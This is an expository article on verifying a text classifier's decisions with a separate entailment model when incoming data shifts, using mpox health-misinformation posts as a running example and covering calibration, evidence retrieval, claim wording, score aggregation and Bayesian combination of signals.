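# Checking a classifier's decisions with a separate entailment model under distribution shift

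## Classifiers, distribution shift and entailment

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list and gives a probability for each label. Companies use classifiers to filter spam, route complaints and flag misinformation. A classifier tends to make more mistakes when incoming text drifts away from its training data, and its probabilities often don't fall to match. One safeguard is an entailment check, which collects evidence relevant to a decision and uses a second model to assess whether that evidence supports or contradicts the decision. The result supplements the classifier's probability.

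A classifier that labels social media posts about health as accurate or misleading might be trained on posts about COVID-19 and later receive posts about mpox, the viral disease formerly known as monkeypox. In *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation*, Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026) tested a classifier design on two collections of COVID-19 posts and one of mpox posts, and found the mpox posts harder to classify. They reported results for each collection separately, so their scores don't measure how well a classifier trained on COVID-19 posts would label mpox posts.

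### What a classifier outputs

The classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. Logits of 3 for "misleading" and 0 for "accurate" become probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The classifier's decision is the label with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) uses the same definition of confidence for large language models that classify text from a few examples in the prompt.

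A classifier's confidence requires no extra computation, and on familiar data it is hard to beat as a predictor of error. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared it with a score that re-runs an image classifier on slightly altered copies of each image. On clean images, confidence identified mistakes better than this score in every model family they tested.

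A model's confidence can be a much weaker guide to which outputs are right on unfamiliar data. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports a test of models that pick out names in financial text. The test measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. For an encoder, a model that labels text without generating any, AUROC was 0.922 on text like its training data but 0.633 and 0.615 on two kinds of unfamiliar text.

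### Why confidence can stay high

Softmax divides a total probability of one among the listed labels, leaving none for "none of these" or "unlike anything in training". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can label it as one of them with high confidence, however little it resembles either. Confidence measures how far one label scores above the others, not how familiar the input is.

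Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. This makes the networks piecewise linear. An input moved far enough in almost any direction stays within one linear piece, where the gap between the logits typically grows with distance and softmax pushes the top probability towards one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that the confidence can get arbitrarily close to one. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, and so are texts of limited length drawn from a fixed vocabulary. For health posts, the theorem therefore illustrates a mechanism but doesn't guarantee high confidence.

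The classifier may have learned the wrong cues, a more mundane cause that probably matters more here. Sikosana (2026), in *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, trained several small models on a COVID-19 collection whose false items came from fact-checking sites and whose true items came from verified publishers. Five networks voting together reached a macro-F1 of 0.996, on a score that weights both labels equally and has a maximum of 1. Sikosana warns that classifiers trained on this kind of data may recognise a post's source or style rather than its truth. Such a classifier would confidently label a false mpox claim "accurate" if it were written like a news report. Earlier work supports this concern. Suprem and Pu (2022), in *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, tested detectors across nine datasets and found that they often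 overfitted their training set and did poorly on other data, though they were more accurate where the new data overlapped with the training data.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Write x for the text and y for its correct label. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

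*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) distinguishes the standard kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the right label for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. The pictures are darker, but a pedestrian should still be labelled as a pedestrian. For the health classifier, covariate shift means posts about rashes and lesions instead of coughs and masks.

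Label shift is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each label, p(x|y), stays the same. In flu season, a larger share of a clinic's patients have flu, but the symptoms of flu don't change. This can make a classifier's probabilities wrong even when no single input looks unusual. Suppose a phrase is four times as common in misleading posts as in accurate ones. If half of all posts are misleading, a post with that phrase has an 80% probability of being misleading. If only one post in ten is misleading, the odds become 4 to 9 and the probability falls to 31%, but a classifier trained on the even mix will still output 80%.

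In concept shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same, so the same input can have a different correct label. A house price that seemed high thirty years ago may be a bargain now. Similarly, a post that reads "This virus spreads mainly through skin contact" is misleading if it is about COVID-19 but accurate if it is about mpox.

Real shifts usually mix these types. Mao, Zhao and Fang (2024), in *Early Detection of Misinformation for Infodemic Management*, compared news from a disease outbreak with entertainment news. Positive words had a different frequency distribution in the two, which is covariate shift. The link between exclamation marks and falsehood also differed, which is concept shift. In entertainment news the share of fake articles was about the same however many exclamation marks they had, while in outbreak news it spiked at one particular level. Mao and colleagues criticise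 earlier methods for adapting misinformation detectors to a new field because they corrected only for covariate shift. Concept shift is harder to measure, since early in an outbreak there are usually no labelled posts, and even experts may know too little about the disease to label them.

### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong decisions and changed streams

Three easily confused problems need different tools. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a single input comes from outside the training distribution. Error detection checks whether a single decision is wrong. Drift detection checks whether a whole stream of inputs has changed.

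A classifier can still be right about an unfamiliar input. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a question-answering model on one dataset, where it got 81% of questions right. On four of five other datasets it still got between 40% and 48% right. A system that rejected every unfamiliar question and accepted every familiar one would discard all those correct answers, and about one in five of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

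Li and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty could identify text from unfamiliar datasets. The model judges how two sentences relate and was 96% accurate on its original dataset. They set the uncertainty threshold to accept 95% of sentence pairs from that dataset, but it also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from a second dataset and more than 92% from a third. A filter that accepted 95% of pairs at random would do about as well, so the method failed at out-of-distribution detection. But the second dataset poses the same task with the same labels, so the model may well have judged many of its pairs correctly, and its high confidence in those cases was justified.

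Drift can't be detected from a single post. Under pure label shift, the proportion of misleading mpox posts could double while each post still looks ordinary. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes looking for drift by re-evaluating the model over time or by running statistical drift detectors on the logs. An entailment check examines one decision at a time, so it is better suited to detecting individual errors.

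### Calibration, abstention and coverage

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Decisions are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by bin size. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that good calibration on one dataset need not carry over to another.

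At a confidence of 0.6, the question-answering model of Kamath and colleagues was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Much smaller changes can also reduce accuracy and calibration. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that when the test text was put into capital letters, one classifier's accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and its calibration error rose from 0.170 to 0.260.

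Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct miscalibrated probabilities when labels are available. It divides all logits by one constant, which softens or sharpens the probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit whose domains included fake news in Portuguese, recommends fitting that constant on a few hundred labelled items from the new domain. That many labelled items are not available in the first weeks of an mpox outbreak.

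Overconfidence under shift is not inevitable. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models stayed far better calibrated under severe shift than older ones, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and more pretraining tended to help. It is less clear how far this applies to text. In the financial-text experiment, a generative model's confidence held up better than the encoder's, but when confidence was measured by how often repeated runs agreed, the most confident outputs under shift could still be "consistently, confidently wrong". Confidence on unfamiliar text is therefore still of some use, but one can't tell from the score alone how far to discount it.

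A classifier can abstain, or decline to give a label, usually because its confidence falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it does label. If the health classifier receives 1,000 posts, labels 600 and passes 400 to a human moderator, its coverage is 60%. Raising the threshold normally increases accuracy but reduces coverage. Kamath and colleagues tested this tradeoff on an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Using confidence to decide when to abstain, the model could answer 48% of the questions with 80% accuracy. If its confidence had ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, it could have answered 75% at the same accuracy.

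Better calibration alone won't close that gap. At a given coverage, abstention depends only on how confidence ranks the decisions, and Kalita and Singh note that temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking. If a false mpox post ranks above a true one before scaling, it still does afterwards. Changing the ranking requires another signal about the decision, which an entailment model might supply.

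### Natural language inference and the idea of the check

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging how two pieces of text relate. An entailment model receives a premise and a hypothesis and assigns one of three labels. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, illustrates them with items from a standard dataset:

- **Entailment:** the premise describes a soccer game with several males playing, and the hypothesis is that some men are playing a sport.
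- **Contradiction:** the premise has a man inspecting a uniform, and the hypothesis is that he is asleep.
- **Neutral:** the premise has an older and a younger man smiling, and the hypothesis is that they are laughing at cats on the floor. They might be. The premise doesn't settle it.

These labels are looser than logical consequence, since they depend on word meanings and everyday knowledge as well as on form. They also concern only the relation between the two texts, so the correct label can be entailment even when both the premise and the hypothesis are false.

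Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, used a separate entailment model to check a question-answering system's output. They turned a question and its proposed answer into a statement, took the sentence containing the answer as the premise, and had the entailment model judge whether the statement followed. The same method works for a classifier, with the evidence as the premise and the decision, written as a sentence, as the hypothesis. Preparing both takes some care, and the entailment model is itself a classifier that can fail on unfamiliar text.

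Suppose the health classifier receives the post "This virus spreads mainly through skin contact" from a thread about mpox. Statements like this were misleading in its COVID-19 training data, so it outputs "misleading" with a confidence of 0.95. The claim to check is then "It is false that mpox spreads mainly through skin contact." The evidence, from a health agency's page, reads "Mpox spreads mainly through direct contact with infected skin." The entailment model should return a contradiction. This counts as a disagreement, so the system can treat the decision as less reliable or pass the post to a moderator. If the evidence had covered only vaccines, the correct verdict would have been neutral, which also counts as a disagreement because the evidence would not support the decision.

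## Turning a decision into a premise and a hypothesis

An entailment model compares two texts, but a classifier outputs only a label. To check a decision, a system has to write the label as a sentence, find text that bears on it, make that text readable out of context, score each pair of evidence and claim, and combine the scores into one verdict. A choice at any of these steps can change the verdict even if the post, the classifier and the entailment model stay the same.

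### Wording the claim

The usual method is to write the hypothesis as a template with a gap for the label. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classifying text without task-specific training, uses templates such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is {label}". "Positive" or "negative" fills the gap, and the review is the premise. This suits sentiment because a review's words usually show whether its author liked the product.

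"Misleading" is harder to word. Take the earlier mpox post, "This virus spreads mainly through skin contact", which the health classifier wrongly called misleading. There are at least two natural ways to write the claim that the entailment model compares with the health agency's sentence:

- "This post is misleading."
- "It is false that mpox spreads mainly through skin contact."

If the hypothesis is "This post is misleading", the correct verdict is neutral, because the agency's page doesn't mention the post. With the longer wording, the correct verdict is contradiction, as before. If the hypothesis kept the post's own phrase, as in "It is false that this virus spreads mainly through skin contact", the verdict would be neutral again, because nothing links "this virus" to mpox.

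Even the wording that works here doesn't fully match the label's meaning. A post can mislead with a true statement by leaving out something important. The classifier would then be right to call it misleading, yet the entailment model would correctly return a contradiction. The claim has to match what the people who labelled the training data meant by "misleading".

Another option is to use the post's statement, "Mpox spreads mainly through skin contact", as the hypothesis. Entailment then supports the label "accurate" and contradiction supports "misleading". This avoids the negation, and the same hypothesis works for both labels.

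In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested how label wording affects an entailment model's performance on 900 Reddit comments about three false or mostly false claims. The model had to sort the comments into those that spread the claim, those that corrected it and the rest. They put each label into the template "This text is about …", first using generic labels such as "spreads misinformation" and then topic-specific ones such as "outrage". With the topic-specific labels, macro-F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.54 on a claim about water ownership in California, but by only 0.03 on a claim about bleach as a COVID-19 cure. The topic-specific sets also had six labels instead of three, so wording wasn't the only thing that changed. The generic labels also produced ungrammatical hypotheses such as "This text is about spreads misinformation".

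*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, in which a language model answered one question per label and only the wording of the question varied. On Reuters news articles, changing "express {}?" to "main topic of article is {}?" raised the micro-averaged score from 60.6 to 80.5. On EU legal documents, though, the vague "express {}?" scored 11.9 and three more specific questions all scored below 10. The wording that sounds best to a person may not work best, so it's safer to choose it using labelled examples. If there are none for the new topic, a system can at least try several wordings and treat a verdict as less reliable if it changes between them.

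Someone should also read the filled-in templates, because an entailment model can assign a high score to a broken hypothesis instead of returning an error. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes a model that gave high entailment to the fragment "Bar is at", apparently because its words overlapped with the premise.

### Finding the evidence

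The simplest premise is the input itself, or a span from it. This is enough when the text alone determines the label. For example, "I was charged twice" supports sending a complaint to the billing department. The input can't be used to check whether a health post is true, because a post entails its own claims even when they are false, so every post would pass as accurate.

A language model used as a classifier can also cite the evidence for its decision. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a method for checking generated text against its sources, numbers the source sentences and has a language model return the numbers of the relevant ones. It discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model can't invent a quotation, but the model can still pick a real sentence that doesn't support the decision.

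Language models often seem to cite text that does not entail the claim they say it supports. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, had three language models fact-check claims and cite a span for each verdict, then used an entailment model to test whether the span entailed the claim. In ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, fewer than half of the "supports" verdicts passed. In the worst case 29.7% passed, although the model's verdicts were 67.4% accurate. The entailment model misses some support, so the true shares are probably higher. The cited span also may not be what led the model to its decision.

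A separate extractor can point to the relevant words instead. Portelli, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Distilling the Evidence to Augment Fact Verification Models*, used one that looks for the words in a Wikipedia passage whose removal would make the passage neutral towards the claim. They checked 100 cases by hand and judged that the extracted words explained the verdict in 88% of refutations and 67% of supported claims. However, the extractor learned from the feedback of a model trained on entailment, so it favours words that change such a model's output. Using a similar model to check the same words is therefore less independent than it looks.

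For health posts, the evidence has to come from outside sources, such as health agencies or fact-checkers. The search query can skew this evidence, since searching for "mpox skin contact myth" tends to find pages that call the claim a myth. *EpiLens* (2026), a system for sorting epidemiology papers, searches with sample passages for every possible label and groups the results by the label they match best. Applied to health posts, this would mean searching for pages that affirm the post's statement as well as pages that deny it. Fact-checking articles need extra care because they repeat the false statements they correct. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* also lists cases in which an entailment model treated reported speech as fact.

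### Ranking what the search returns

A search usually returns more text than is useful. Ranking it by similarity to the claim can put unhelpful sentences near the top. For example, "We discuss later whether mpox spreads through skin contact" is very similar to the claim but gives no evidence for or against it. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead ranked sentences by their entailment and contradiction scores. On contracts of about 80 sentences, this put a relevant passage first 61% of the time and beat every similarity method they tried.

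Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, got the opposite result on 1,000 claims from three fact-checking datasets. They scored each ranking by how far down a reader must go to have enough evidence. The score is 1 if the reader needs no more than the minimum number of sentences, 1/2 with one extra sentence, 1/3 with two, and so on. Entailment scores averaged 0.31, similarity 0.47, and the language model GPT-4o, choosing one sentence at a time in light of those already chosen, 0.75. The gap depended heavily on how many sentences the claim needed:

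| Ranking method | One sentence needed | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, one sentence at a time | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Alt and colleagues suggest that an entailment model labels a sentence neutral when it contains only part of the proof, so the sentence ranks lower. Schuster and colleagues note that most sentences in their material made sense alone, so this problem may not have been visible in the contracts. If a claim is likely to need several passages, it seems better to rank them by similarity or with a language model, and to use the entailment model only for the verdict.

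### Making the evidence readable on its own

Suppose the agency's page reads "Mpox is a viral disease. It spreads mainly through direct contact with infected skin." If the system extracts only the second sentence, the premise doesn't identify what spreads. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports that an entailment model classified "However, it was not implemented until 1998" as neutral towards a claim that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The preceding sentence had named the language.

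Lost context can also produce false contradictions. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, which checks generated text against a source document. The paper reports that HallDetect's main bottleneck is pronouns separated from the words they refer to, which show up as spurious contradictions.

The easiest remedy is to attach the page's title to every sentence, as Portelli and colleagues did. A system can also supply the surrounding text. VeriTrail uses a language model to pick out relevant sentences, but passes the whole source passage to the step that decides the verdict. That much text may be too long for smaller entailment models. When *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* added context, the premise often exceeded the model's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces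 of words).

The remaining option is to rewrite the sentence so that it stands alone, as Chen and colleagues did in their question-answering pipeline. Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025), in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, identify the ambiguous parts of a sentence, find text elsewhere in the document that clarifies them, and plan the new sentence before writing it. *From Articles to Premises* (2026), which covers evidence from fact-checking articles, keeps both the original sentence and a rewritten one. This is a sensible precaution because, on a page comparing mpox with smallpox, a rewriter could replace "it" with the wrong disease, and the entailment model could not detect the error.

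### Scoring each pair

For each passage *i*, the entailment model gives three softmax scores: e for entailment, n for neutral and c for contradiction. Schuster and colleagues warn against reading these scores as probabilities, especially on unfamiliar text.

The length of the premise affects how well an entailment model performs. In the five datasets Schuster and colleagues trained on, the average premise length ranged from 17 to 80 tokens. Their model handled somewhat longer premises, but its performance fell sharply near its input limit, where they had to cut the text. Cutting can remove the sentence needed to judge the hypothesis. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that an entailment model missed altered facts in summaries when the relevant part of the source had been cut. Scoring the source in pieces worked best on summaries but took about twenty times as much computation.

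Short passages isolate details but separate facts that belong together, so HallDetect divides the source at five scales, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts. This gives at most 31 overlapping passages, and the entailment model scores the claim against each one.

### Combining several passages

This example uses the claim "It is false that mpox spreads mainly through skin contact" and five passages. The scores are invented. The older article, which is out of date and is about where infections came from, illustrates a plausible misreading.

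| Passage | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency page on skin contact | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Older article on infections from animals | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Page on vaccine supply | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| List of symptoms | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| History of the name | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The simplest rule takes the highest entailment score:

support = max(e₁, …, eₙ)

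The rule gives 0.80 here, so the classifier's wrong decision looks well supported. The agency's page has no effect on this result because the rule never uses the contradiction scores.

Averaging the *k* highest entailment scores makes the result less dependent on one passage:

support = (e₍₁₎ + … + e₍ₖ₎) / k

where e₍₁₎ is the highest score, e₍₂₎ the next highest, and so on. With *k* = 3, support falls to 0.29. That happens to help here, but the average would bury a single decisive passage just as easily. One passage at 0.95 and two near zero average about 0.32. Several copies of one press release, meanwhile, would count as several pieces of evidence. Contradiction still plays no part.

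HallDetect takes separate maxima for support and contradiction and subtracts one from the other:

score = max(e₁, …, eₙ) − max(c₁, …, cₙ)

The two maxima can come from different passages. For the mpox claim, the score is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, so the contradiction now lowers the score. But the difference doesn't show how much evidence there was. Oukelmoun and colleagues give an illustrative example in which a summary mentions underground parking at new train stations and the source doesn't mention parking. The best support is 0.06 and the best contradiction is 0.21, which also gives −0.15. A system should keep both maxima, not just their difference, so that it can distinguish a sharp conflict between sources from a near-total lack of evidence.

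Schuster and colleagues had already used separate maxima in 2022, choosing the larger one if it passed 0.5 and returning neutral otherwise. They also tried joining the most supportive and most contradictory passages into one premise and running the entailment model again. On contracts, this raised the average F1 for entailment and contradiction from 0.415 to 0.528, but it barely helped a model already trained on such contracts.

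### Why a maximum inflates support

Adding a passage can raise a maximum but never lower it. Suppose the entailment model wrongly reports strong support for a share *q* of irrelevant passages, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false support among *n* irrelevant passages is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 2%, the chance is about 10% with five passages, 47% with 31 and 87% with 100. Real errors aren't independent, particularly when passages overlap as HallDetect's do, so the chance probably grows more slowly. But a threshold that works for five passages will be too lenient for a hundred. Taking separate maxima doesn't remove the problem, because false contradictions accumulate in the same way.

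Results from Dey and Collomosse are consistent with this. An entailment model alone was 91.7% accurate on a dataset with one hand-picked piece of evidence per claim, but only 63.9% and 53.6% accurate on two datasets with pools of retrieved documents. The larger pools can't account for the whole drop. A language model also did worse on those two datasets, though its accuracy fell less, and the hand-picked dataset resembles the entailment model's training data.

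Taking the maximum score across passages can also miss support that is spread over several of them. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that blocks unsupported answers. The system wrongly blocked 35% of sound claims when it scored passages one by one and took the maximum, but only 6.4% when it joined the passages into one premise, and it didn't let more bad claims through. So for claims with several parts, a system should also score the best few passages together, if they fit in the model's input.

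### Checking the parts against the whole claim

A system can also divide the claim instead of joining passages. HallDetect breaks a generated text into single statements and checks each one. But dividing a single statement further can lose the meaning that connects its parts. For example, "Mpox spreads mainly through skin contact" contains a disease, an event and a route. A page that says mpox *can* spread through skin contact covers all three but doesn't support "mainly".

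Dey and Collomosse tested this kind of division by splitting claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. A language model looked for a span to support or contradict each part, and the system combined the results into a verdict. On short claims written from Wikipedia, splitting lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. They then added claim-conditioned re-scoring, in which the language model checks whether any verbatim span supports or contradicts the *full* claim. The system changes the verdict if it conflicts with the result of this check. This raised accuracy to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting had hurt performance, re-scoring recovered 53% of the loss.

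Asking the model for a verdict directly was often more accurate than re-scoring. But in eleven of twelve combinations, a larger share of the "supports" verdicts were based on text that entailed the claim with re-scoring than with direct answers.

Dey and Collomosse also added a fixed rule to catch patchwork support, in which separate documents each cover part of a claim but don't describe the same event. An entailment model scores every three-sentence window of the documents against the full claim. The rule withdraws a fragile "supports" verdict if the highest entailment score is below 0.4 or the highest contradiction score is above 0.85, unless there is very strong entailment elsewhere. The rule increased the share of properly supported verdicts in ten of twelve combinations. Some of that gain is guaranteed because the same entailment model is used to apply the rule and measure the result.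 But a separately trained model showed the same direction of change in 13 of 16 comparisons, so the gain is probably real.

No such rule can recover a passage that the extraction step missed. In the remaining errors, the evidence was often about the wrong person, event or property, and checking it again couldn't help.

### What to do with a neutral verdict

A verdict may be neutral because the passage is off topic, contains only part of the evidence needed, or begins with an "it" whose referent is missing, or because the claim is badly worded. None of these is evidence that the classifier is wrong, whereas a contradiction is. A system should therefore record neutral verdicts and contradictions separately, even though both count as disagreements.

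Missing support can be a weak sign of error. Dey and Collomosse applied an entailment model to 2,036 "supports" verdicts, using evidence that people had selected. The model confirmed 79% of the 1,550 correct verdicts and 5.6% of the 486 incorrect ones. The verdicts it confirmed were almost always right, but these figures also imply that about 41% of those it failed to confirm were right. That share could well be higher with evidence from an automatic search.

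Some systems give the same verdict to claims the evidence contradicts and claims it doesn't address. HallDetect flags a text with a single claim unless the claim scores above 0.5. A claim with purely neutral evidence scores near zero, so HallDetect flags it just as it flags a contradicted one. On news summaries, it caught at least 96% of the unfaithful texts, but around four in ten of its flags were false alarms. This strictness makes sense for summaries, where anything not in the source is an error, but a health post can be accurate even if the search found nothing about it. VeriTrail's "Not Fully Supported" verdict also covers both contradicted claims and claims the sources don't address, although it has a separate "Inconclusive" verdict for ambiguous or conflicting sources.

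Another mistake is to drop the neutral score. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a rule that weights five sentences by relevance, sums their entailment scores (E) and contradiction scores (C), and computes E / (E + C). It returns "Support" if this share is at least 0.52 and "Contradict" if it is at most 0.48. If the five sentences are almost entirely neutral, with E = 0.06 and C = 0.04, the share is 0.60 and the rule returns "Support". One set of test claims contained no neutral cases, and "Not Enough Evidence" was scored as an error, so testing on it couldn't reveal this problem.

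A neutral verdict should first lead to another search for evidence, with more context, other search terms or several passages together. VeriTrail does something similar when it traces a text back through intermediate drafts. After a "Not Fully Supported" verdict, it searches the sources of everything it has just checked, including the sources of drafts where it found no evidence, in case it missed some.

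If the verdict is still neutral, the system should treat it as a missing answer. It can fall back on the classifier's own probability and its usual rule for abstaining. Flagging every neutral case would send moderators many correct decisions early in an outbreak, when little reliable text exists. For example, if a search finds nothing useful for 400 of 1,000 mpox posts, and the classifier is right about 85% of those 400, moderators would have to review 340 correct decisions to catch 60 mistakes.

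When there is both strong support and strong contradiction, a moderator should see both passages. Good ranking helps here too. In a small study by Alt and colleagues, five people checked claims using either a ranked list that they could stop reading at any time or a fixed selection of sentences. With the ranked list, they reached the right verdict 94% of the time, compared with 74% for the fixed selection, and read fewer sentences on average.

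## Combining the verdict with the classifier's probability

After an entailment check, a system has both the classifier's confidence in its decision and the entailment model's verdict on that decision. Almost any rule for combining these signals works when they agree, but the rules give different results when the signals conflict, such as when the classifier labels the mpox post misleading and the health agency's page contradicts that decision.

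To compare the rules, suppose the classifier's confidence p is 0.90 and the agency's page again gives an entailment score e of 0.02 and a contradiction score c of 0.95.

### Vetoes

The bluntest rule ignores the classifier's confidence once the evidence contradicts the decision:

accept if p ≥ t and c < θ, otherwise reject

Here t and θ are fixed thresholds. The mpox decision fails whether p is 0.60 or 0.99.

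Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, use a veto to check scientific claims. A language model splits each claim into conditions and marks some as critical, and an entailment model compares each condition with the evidence. A claim is refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and supported only if there is evidence for every critical condition. They justify this rule on the grounds that affirming a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one, and that abstaining carries no penalty.

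They also abstain when the evidence is too evenly balanced. Their confidence score is the gap between the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score. In the earlier example with five passages, these were 0.80 and 0.95, so the veto would refute the decision with a confidence of only 0.15. Abstaining in such cases is sensible, but if a claim has several critical conditions, only the largest gap counts. A claim refuted by a narrow margin on one condition can therefore get high confidence from another condition that the evidence clearly supports.

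### Weighted averages

A weighted average lets each signal offset the other:

combined = w · p + (1 − w) · s

Here s is a support score from the entailment model and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Li, Li and Wan (2026), in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, averaged two models that judge whether a cited paper supports a claim, with weights of 0.70 and 0.30. Their benchmark score stayed between 79.0 and 79.4 as the second model's weight rose from 0.10 to 0.50, but fell to 76.7 when they used that model alone. However, both models had been trained on the task, unlike an off-the-shelf entailment model.

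The choice of s matters more. If s is e and w is 0.7, the mpox decision gets 0.64. The irrelevant page on vaccine supply, with an entailment score of 0.05, would give 0.65, so the rule barely distinguishes contradiction from missing evidence. Setting s to (1 + e − c)/2 separates them, giving 0.64 for the agency's page and 0.78 for the vaccine page. But the vaccine page still lowers the result by 12 points even though it is irrelevant, which is another reason to treat a neutral verdict as a missing answer.

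An average also can't exceed its larger input, even when two separate sources agree. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021) describes a product rule that can. For a decision that is either right or wrong, it becomes:

combined = p · s / (p · s + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Two scores of 0.90 now give 0.99. The rule is optimal if the two signals err independently and the decision was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand. It also treats both scores as accurate probabilities. For the mpox decision, s is 0.035 and the result is 0.25, a large drop to base on a score that isn't a reliable probability.

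Some systems change the weight according to the scores. Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues*, combined a text model with an audio model to judge spoken claims. They tried five rules, including a fixed average, an override and a weight that shifts towards audio when the audio score is high, and kept whichever did best on 162 to 180 validation examples. The text model alone was also an option, but a combination did best in all 18 searches. On test data, though, the combination had a lower average AUROC than text alone in four of six settings, and its largest gain, from 0.819 to 0.839, wasn't statistically significant. The searches had probably fitted chance patterns in the small validation sets.

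### Learned weights

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a system can learn them from decisions that people have marked right or wrong:

combined = logistic(w₁ · p + w₂ · s)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues used this rule for their question-answering model and tuned it on 100 examples from the model's training dataset. They needed the output only to rank answers. A system that uses the output as a probability should add a constant to z so that the average output can match the actual share of correct decisions.

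If the input is p itself, the step from 0.90 to 0.99 counts the same as the step from 0.50 to 0.59, although the first cuts the stated chance of error tenfold. Replacing p with its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), fixes this.

A learned rule can also pick up a relationship that holds only in its training data. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic rule to predict the errors of language models that choose among listed options. They left out a measure of how unfamiliar each input was because, with only two example shifts to learn from, the rule would have learned that the model is usually wrong on unfamiliar inputs. That relationship doesn't hold for unfamiliar but easy questions, or for familiar-looking ones that the model gets confidently wrong.

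### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule takes the weight of a verdict from the check's measured error rates. It starts from the odds that the decision is right, p / (1 − p), and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(verdict | decision right) / P(verdict | decision wrong)

A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the decision is right. A neutral or contradiction verdict counts as a flag, and an entailment verdict counts as a pass. Suppose the check flags 78.5% of wrong decisions and 17.5% of right ones, the rates Chen and colleagues found on one set of questions. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.175 / 0.785, or about 0.22, which lowers the odds to about 2 and the probability to 0.67. A pass has a ratio of 0.825 / 0.215, or about 3.8, which raises the odds to about 34.5 and the probability to 0.97.

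The same calculation works with counts. Of 10,000 decisions made with 0.90 confidence, 9,000 should be right and 1,000 wrong. The check flags 1,575 of the right ones and 785 of the wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged decisions are right.

The effect of a flag depends on the classifier's initial confidence. A flag lowers a confidence of 0.60 to 0.25, but a confidence of 0.99 only to 0.96. With these rates, a flagged decision is more likely wrong than right only if the classifier's confidence was below about 0.82. At a confidence of 0.99, rejecting every flagged decision would discard 22 right decisions for each wrong one.

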